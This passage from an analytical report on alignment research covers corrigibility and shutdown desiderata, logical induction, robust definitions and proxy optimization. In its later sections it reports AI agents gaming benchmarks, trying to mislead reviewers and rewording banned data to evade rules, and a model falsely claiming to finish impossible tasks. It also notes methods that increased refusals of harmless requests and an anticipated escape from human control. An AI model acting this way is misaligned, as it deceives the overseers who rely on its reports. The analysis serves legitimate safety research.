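One part of this plan, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is close to the original problem. It aims to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reason, as when the camera shows a diamond because of a fake. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has turned this aim into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold. Without such a conjecture, the problem can't yet be handed to an outside mathematician.

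ARC has a narrower statement it can hand over, the "matching sampling principle". People usually estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs. The principle is that for every type of network, some method can do at least as well by analysing the weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC has such a method for simple networks and would like academics to extend it to other types.

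The version of the problem that ARC gives to others averages over networks with random weights, whereas the networks that worry people are trained. An academic could solve the stated problem for a new type of network without addressing this difference. ARC plans to deal with it separately, by identifying structure as training adds it to the weights, but the same researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. In *Returning to ARC*, written when he came back to lead the organization in 2026, Christiano gives it about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete.

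### The Benford test

Another practice is to replace a list of tests with one condition that implies them all. Researchers did this for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that the rules of mathematics already make true or false but that nobody has had time to work out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that ordinary probability theory rules out such uncertainty, because anyone who follows its rules must be certain of every logical fact.

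Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, proposed a minimum standard for programs that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. It uses a sequence of rapidly growing powers of 3:

- 3 ↑ 3 = 3³ = 27
- 3 ↑↑ 3 = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3 ↑↑↑ 3 = a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below

Probably nobody will ever know the first digit of the third number. But Benford's law, which describes first digits in many sets of numbers, gives the digit *d* a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For the digit 1, this is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. A program passes the Benford test if it runs within a set time limit and the probability it assigns to "the first digit is 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as the sequence continues.

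Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a programmer can pass the test by writing the answer into the program. A program that assigns probability log₁₀ 2 to every sentence would pass. It would give "0 = 1" a probability of 0.301, and the probabilities of any sentence and its negation would add up to only 0.602, even though one of them must be true.

They therefore generalized the test to every sequence of sentences whose truth values no fast program can distinguish from tosses of a biased coin, and wrote an algorithm that passes it. To assign a probability to a sentence, the algorithm compares it with groups of similar sentences whose truth it has had time to determine. For each candidate probability, it searches for short programs that pick out a subgroup where the proportion of true sentences differs noticeably from that probability. It then chooses the probability against which these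 subgroups provide the weakest evidence.

This excludes the program with one answer for everything, but it still doesn't establish all the properties that researchers want. Some sentences can't be proved or disproved from the usual axioms, and Garrabrant and colleagues could not say whether their algorithm ever settles on a probability for them. They also wanted probabilities to be coherent, which requires, for example, that

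P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

They left open whether any program could pass the generalized test and also approach coherent probabilities. Their result shows only that passing the test does not prove that the algorithm has these properties; it may still have them.

### One criterion for many properties

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and different co-authors replaced such tests with a single criterion. It treats a program's probability for a sentence as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The program revises its prices every day as it proves more sentences. It meets the criterion if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss.

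Suppose that the program keeps pricing both a sentence and its negation at 0.6. Each day, a trader can sell one ticket of each kind, together for 1.20. Exactly one of them will pay out 1, so the trader makes a risk-free 0.20. To meet the criterion, the program has to correct its prices until this profit disappears. The same reasoning applies to patterns. If about 30 per cent of the sentences in some sequence are true and the program keeps pricing them at 0.5, a trader can profit by selling them.

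Garrabrant and co-authors proved that any program that meets the criterion settles on a probability for every sentence, that these probabilities are coherent in the limit, and that the program learns the frequencies of patterns that look random. They also showed how to construct such a program. Researchers no longer had to add these properties one by one and hope they were compatible.

But the guarantees concern the long run. A trader can win only a finite amount in any finite period, so a program could price every sentence at 0.5 for its first trillion days, then switch to the prices of a program that meets the criterion, and still meet the criterion itself. As with the agents who put off pressing a button, there is no deadline. A reasoner with limited time needs to know how accurate its probabilities will be when it has to act, and the criterion gives no useful bound on this. The known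 construction is also far too slow for practical use. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* claims only that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning involves.

This practice also depends on finding a suitable criterion. Nobody has found one for shutdown that implies everything on the 2015 list, and impossibility theorems suggest that some combinations of conditions can't be met. Without such a criterion, researchers have to examine the conditions individually.

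### An audit of the shutdown desiderata

The following audit is this report's own analysis of the five desiderata of Soares and colleagues. It considers which trivial agent would satisfy each one, what each assumes, and whether each covers successors.

| Desideratum | Trivial agent | Assumption | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incentive to shut down after a press | One that always prefers to be off | The signal reaches the agent, and somebody can define a safe shutdown | Not covered unless the definition of shutdown includes them |
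| 2. No incentive to prevent a press | One that is indifferent to everything | An agent with no reason to block the button will not block it as a side effect | Not covered if the agent builds them for another purpose and they block the button |
| 3. No incentive to cause a press | One that is indifferent to everything | People can recognize danger without the agent's help | Not covered if the agent builds them for another purpose and they cause a press |
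| 4. Incentive to build subagents and successors only if they obey | One that refuses to build anything | Somebody can distinguish an agent from a tool | Covers those the agent builds, but they might build disobedient ones |
| 5. Otherwise maximize U_N | An ordinary maximizer that ignores the button | U_N is safe enough to follow until somebody presses the button | Covered only if U_N happens to mention them |

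Soares and colleagues wanted an agent to meet all five together, so it matters whether one trivial agent can meet several. Consider this utility function:

- 1 if nobody presses the button
- 1 if somebody presses it and the agent and everything it has built stop
- 0 if somebody presses it and anything keeps running

Once somebody presses the shutdown button, the agent prefers to stop. If shutdown always works, the agent expects a utility of 1 whether or not anybody presses the button, so it has no incentive to prevent or cause a press. If there is an even chance of a press, building a machine that can't be stopped would reduce the agent's expected utility from 1 to 0.5, so it won't build one. This agent meets the first four desiderata, but it has no reason to do any work.

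The example also reveals an assumption about reliability. If shutdown fails 1 per cent of the time, a press is worth 0.99 and no press is worth 1, so the agent has a small incentive to prevent the button from being pressed. The five desiderata don't specify how reliable the shutdown mechanism has to be.

Only the fifth desideratum requires useful work, and its word "maximize" causes the conflict with the fourth that Soares and colleagues identified. A revised statement could require the agent to accept a limited loss to preserve shutdown, for example up to 1 per cent of U_N. In the earlier construction example, careful software was worth 100 and careless software 100.01, so the agent would have to write the careful version. If careful software were worth only 98, the rule would allow the careless version, and the designers would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

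The fourth desideratum needs a different repair. It could require each successor to obey shutdown commands and to build only successors that meet the same requirement. This would close the gap after the first generation, but an agent that accepts only proofs would then face the Löbian obstacle.

This audit benefited from hindsight because its questions come from failures that researchers had already found. It also would not have revealed that the indifference formula rewards an agent for building an arm that presses the button on tails, because the third desideratum already forbids that arm and the fault is in the formula.

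## What problem statements can be trusted to specify

An audit can expose gaps in a problem statement, but researchers disagree about what even a careful statement could achieve. Some look for definitions that will hold under any amount of optimization. Others expect their statements to fail and want to learn from the failures, or treat a statement as a score to revise whenever a solver exploits it. The people who pose a problem may also not have decided what they want, in which case no statement can capture it.

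### Definitions that survive optimization

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people can avoid Goodhart's law. He uses "true name" for a mathematical definition that keeps working as intended however hard anyone optimizes for it. His example is a device that handles secret signals and gives off radio waves. Its engineers might require zero correlation between the radio waves and the secret, but an eavesdropper using more advanced statistics could still learn something about the secret. If the engineers require zero mutual information instead, no analysis of the radio waves alone will reveal anything about it.

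A small invented example shows the difference. Suppose the secret X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the strength of the radio signal is Y = X²:

| Secret, X | Radio signal, Y | X · Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The correlation is zero because the covariance is zero:

E[XY] − E[X] · E[Y] = 0 − 0 · 2/3 = 0.

Yet an eavesdropper who detects no signal knows that the secret is 0. Mutual information picks up every kind of dependence:

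I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

Here it is 2 · (1/3) · log₂ 1.5 + (1/3) · log₂ 3, or about 0.92 bits. The whole secret contains log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the radio signal reveals more than half of it.

One reader objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information by measurement. Two unconnected coins, tossed three times, might both land heads, heads, tails. The mutual information calculated from that sample is 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero. Wentworth replied that small errors do little harm if they stay small everywhere. If a measure is never more than 1 unit away from the true value, choosing the option with the highest measure gives a result at most 2 units worse than the best option. Goodhart's law becomes a problem when a measure is accurate in familiar cases and badly wrong in others.

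A stronger objection to the example is that the eavesdropper may observe more than the radio signal. Suppose the device's electricity use and radio signal are independent random bits, and the secret is 1 exactly when they differ. The radio signal alone has zero mutual information with the secret, but an eavesdropper who also reads the electricity meter knows the secret exactly. Mutual information is still the right concept, but the engineers should have measured it between the secret and everything the eavesdropper can observe. The impact penalty had a similar gap, because it measured one robot's abilities but not the helper's.

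### Recognizing a good definition in advance

Wentworth suggests looking for definitions that turn up in many unrelated places, and checking that whatever satisfies a definition also has the other properties people expect. Physicists trust their definition of force partly because it has a reliable relationship with mass and acceleration. One reader doubted that researchers can always tell in advance which definitions will be widely useful, since complex numbers and conservation laws seemed much less so when people first introduced them.

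The check on expected properties works well on the earlier cases. The logical induction criterion passes much of it, because many separate properties provably follow from that one condition. The utility indifference formula fails, because an agent that uses it won't preserve its ability to shut down. Unrestricted causal abstraction also fails, because it finds algorithms in networks with random weights.

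But somebody has to think of the right property to check. A reader raised the electricity meter after Wentworth had offered zero mutual information as his model of a robust definition. That is a reason to ask many people to attack a definition, and to be cautious about one that has survived only its proposers' attacks.

### A goal that has to be right as written

Orthogonal, an alignment research organization, relies on its problem statement more than any other group discussed here. It wants to write a goal entirely in mathematics and build an AI system that takes this goal as input and pursues it. The goal should lead a reasoner with unlimited computing power to act well. Orthogonal rejects goals that point to concepts inside a trained model, because those concepts may change as the system learns. The probe results partly support this worry, since probes meant to find a model's beliefs often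 found other features.

Orthogonal expects the system to leave human control and improve itself far beyond human abilities. Nobody could then correct the goal, so it would have to be right the first time. Experience in formal mathematics suggests this would be hard. The maintainers of the Lean collection released some unfaithful statements even though they had a written source to check each one against. People writing a formal goal would have only their own intentions to check it against.

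Orthogonal thinks its plan would succeed in fewer than half of possible futures, and perhaps fewer than a tenth, but expects that in most futures where anything succeeds, it will be this plan.

### Statements that researchers expect to fail

Soares and colleagues expected much less of their five desiderata. They wrote that their proposals would "fail in enlightening ways" and that the eventual framework for corrigibility would quite likely look nothing like theirs.

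Some later work supports using a problem statement this way. "Corrigibility" suggested that counterfactual reasoning might remove the incentive to manage the news. Causal indifference, a 2016 method in which the agent plans for two imagined worlds, used this kind of reasoning and gave the agent a reason to keep its subagents stoppable. "Corrigibility" also raised the question of whether a solution would have to abandon utility maximization, and Thornley later dropped one of the standard assumptions of that approach.

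Almost any failure can seem enlightening afterwards, so a fairer test is whether the next problem statement was better. By that standard, work on the shutdown problem has made slow progress. The sixth desideratum of 2019, which requires an agent to maintain whatever it needs to shut down, came from watching a corrected agent lose its equipment. But more than ten years after the original paper, researchers still disagree about which desiderata to keep.

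Handing over this kind of statement to someone else is also risky. The 2015 researchers knew that their list was provisional, and they looked for bad behaviour that their own formula would produce. But a specialist or an AI agent who receives only the five conditions might reasonably stop once a formula meets them.

### Scores that people revise

Researchers who automate alignment work need something a solver can use hundreds of times, so they rely on scores. They defend these scores by adding checks the solver can't see and by changing the score when a solver exploits it.

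The August 2026 study of ten alignment failures is the most careful example so far. Chen and colleagues told the agents which benchmarks would count but kept the test questions secret. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The paper was then frozen so the agent couldn't change its rationale after seeing the result. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the held-out data.

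A held-out test can share the faults of the test used for optimization. For deception, the researchers held out an entirely different benchmark. For power seeking, they held out some games from a collection of text adventures and let the agents optimize on others. Success on the held-out games shows that a method works on new stories, but both sets rely on the same conception of power seeking. The open-ended Petri audits were a more independent check.

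Soares and colleagues would probably distrust the revisions. They compare penalties for particular kinds of bad behaviour to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. The heating coil is still too hot, and the new part has to counteract it. The April study fits this comparison, because the agents found new shortcuts each time the researchers patched the test environment. The comparison fits less well when a revision changes what the solver is rewarded for, as requiring progress on several benchmarks at once did. The resulting methods generalized better than one developed on a single benchmark.

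Expert review is meant to catch problems that scores miss. Anthropic built TASTE, a benchmark that compares models' judgements of research proposals with those of experienced AI safety researchers. The experts often disagreed about which answer was correct, so the benchmark concentrates on cases where they agree. This makes it a fairer test of models but leaves out the proposals for which a reliable judge would be most useful.

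A shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of adding checks. Suppose each of ten tests has a 30 per cent chance of passing a bad method. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten pass it is about 6 in a million. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the tests share a false assumption that makes them all pass the method, the total rises to slightly more than 5 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

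### What a score leaves out

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophy paper, explains when maximizing a fixed score eventually makes things worse. It assumes that a true utility function depends on many features of the world and a proxy on only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. Anyone who keeps maximizing the proxy will end up driving every feature it omits to its lowest possible value, because any resources left there could raise the proxy instead.

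In Neth's example, the features are happiness, x, and beauty, y. The true value is x + y, and the available resources allow any combination with

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best combination has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. If people maximize happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure, they finish with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Maximizing this crude proxy lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 if they started with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if they started with 2 of each.

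Neth proposes two conditions to separate such cases. Under "minimal balance", the best possible state has more than the minimum of at least one omitted feature, so maximizing the proxy can't reach it. Under "actual balance", some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than the current one. Minimal balance holds from either starting point in the example, but actual balance holds only when people start with 3 of each.

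The August study had a similar case. In its week-long run, the score did not include helpfulness, and the top-scoring methods made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The researchers noticed because they had decided in advance to measure refusals.

Neth's account doesn't explain every case. The CCS loss has perfect solutions that follow a coin flip. They score exactly as well as the correct answers, and reaching them doesn't involve trading away an omitted good. Similarly, the five explanations of Mia's crisps all fit her behaviour perfectly, so the problem is too few constraints, and a gentler search wouldn't fix it.

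One remedy the paper tests is changing the proxy along the way. Neth defends critics of AI benchmarks who "move the goalposts", arguing that they are often updating an imperfect measure. But choosing the right change every time would require measurements of the true utility, and people use proxies because they lack those. A more modest remedy is to stop optimizing when things get worse, but that can be hard to tell if the effects are delayed or have other possible causes.

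### Purposes that nobody has settled

Neth assumes a true utility function that a proxy can fail to match, but the assumption is weak. Minimal balance requires only that some states are best, and actual balance requires only a ranking, which may be incomplete. Someone could go further and argue that the people who pose an alignment problem don't yet have a definite purpose.

One of Wentworth's readers made such an argument about human values. A person's preferences can contradict each other or concern things that don't exist, such as ghosts, so an AI system can't simply satisfy them. If it aims instead for results the person will later approve of, it can succeed by brainwashing them. What the system should do with confused preferences is itself a question about values, and people may not have an answer ready.

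Wentworth thinks concepts often look hopelessly messy until someone finds the right definition. He also points out that people can sometimes get what they want without describing it. In a story he uses, a Soviet factory made tiny, useless nails when it was rewarded for the number of nails, and huge ones when it was rewarded for weight. Competitive markets and sellers' reputations later led manufacturers to make good nails, though nobody had written a formula for nail quality. This works under known conditions, and a manufacturer clever enough to manipulate the market would break them. Nail buyers also mostly know what they want to do with the nails.

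The shutdown problem is less settled. In 2015 Soares and colleagues said it was still somewhat unclear exactly which behaviours a designer should encourage. Setting a limit, such as 1 per cent, on the useful work an agent gives up to preserve its shutdown button would be a new decision, because nobody had a figure in mind when the original list was written.

Even so, the purpose was definite enough to rule out some solutions. Without a theory of corrigibility, researchers could still reject the agent that builds an arm to press its own button, and they rejected the coin-following probes and the anti-rational Mia just as easily. The ELK problem uses this by defining a clear failure and leaving success partly open. So when a purpose is unsettled, a statement can more safely specify what a solution must not do than certify that a solution is good. But a list of exclusions is incomplete, because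 it covers only the failures somebody has imagined.

### How hard the solver searches

Wentworth argues that definitions need to be robust because future AI systems will have great optimization power. A few researchers search through far fewer possible solutions, so one might expect a rough problem statement to be safe for them to use.

How far a problem statement can be trusted depends partly on how common the unwanted solutions are. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits a gap in the statement and gets a top score, a solver that tries ten candidates has about a 1 per cent chance of finding such a candidate, and a solver that tries 1,600 has about an 80 per cent chance. For the CCS loss, nearly every possible set of labels was unwanted, so even a single attempt could go wrong. Some probes failed or succeeded depending only on their random starting point.

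How well an honest search for a solution works as a safeguard also depends on how the solution is used. Four people wrote the indifference formula after fairly ordinary research, and they were trying to serve its purpose. But the formula is a utility function, so an agent that uses it will search its own options for whatever scores highest. The researchers' good intentions do not protect against that second search, which caused both of the formula's main failures. An honest search is a better safeguard when the solution is a theorem, because nobody will go on to maximize it.

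AI solvers can exploit a statement without trying to. Aletheia solved unintended versions of Erdős problems partly because they were often easier than the intended ones.

### Whether anybody notices in time

Scientists often recover from bad definitions and mistaken theories. Bowkis and colleagues note that physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. They argue that alignment researchers can't count on this kind of correction, because the experiment that decisively reveals a mistake may be the deployment of a dangerous system.

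*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for UK AISI's alignment team, makes a similar point about AIs that do research. Developers who want a more capable model can measure its abilities and try again. An early AI researcher might produce alignment work that looks good, but nobody could safely test it by building a superintelligence. According to the note, much depends on whether alignment has tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback. People disagree about how far progress on measurable goals carries over to hard-to-measure ones.

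Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He thinks much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research worries him more, because reviewers can often do little except think about it. He expects automated empirical work to help by testing and improving the AI systems that would do the conceptual research.

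The known cases give some support to both positions. Soares and colleagues found the faults in utility indifference on paper, and Anthropic found that a method with a high PGR gave no clear benefit on a larger model. Neither discovery required a dangerous system. But these are only the failures that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many others remain undiscovered. The PGR trial also didn't test whether the method would help people supervise a system more capable than themselves.

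Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to measure how often reviewers miss a bad solution. An AI agent could hide errors in a set of research papers, and a second team could try to catch them with the help of other agents. Researchers could also ask a non-expert to judge answers that only an expert can check, then compare the non-expert's verdict with the known answer. These experiments would give an estimate at least for errors that some expert can recognize.

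### Giving the solver the purpose in words

If a capable AI solver can read, its users could supplement the score with a few paragraphs explaining why they want the problem solved. This would probably help when a solver has misunderstood something, as Aletheia did with some technical terms.

Explanations help less if the solver understands the purpose and pursues the score anyway. In the August study, the instructions described the behaviour to fix and listed the forbidden methods. The agents mostly complied, as far as the monitors could tell. But some of the agents that Chen and colleagues caught cheating clearly understood the rules. Besides the reruns in search of a lucky score, in ten cases the agent created training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. One agent planned to vary the wording of a banned kind of data and then defend it as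 a "generic pressure pattern".

Harder tasks seem to make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29 per cent of samples. Any programmer would know the user wanted working code. A solver that falsely claims to have finished a task may also falsely claim that its answer serves the stated purpose.

In the same study, Chen and colleagues tested another kind of guidance by starting 30 runs from ideas written by experienced researchers and letting the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups reached similar scores, which suggests that the agents didn't need help to raise the score. But an idea for a method doesn't explain why anyone wants the problem solved, and the comparison used the benchmarks that the agents were optimizing.

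The Erdős problems would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give one copy of a solver the bare problems and another copy the same problems with definitions, references and a sentence on what Erdős wanted to know. They could then count how many of each copy's correct answers miss the point. Mathematicians can usually tell which answers do. For an alignment problem, the reviewers would first have to agree on its purpose.
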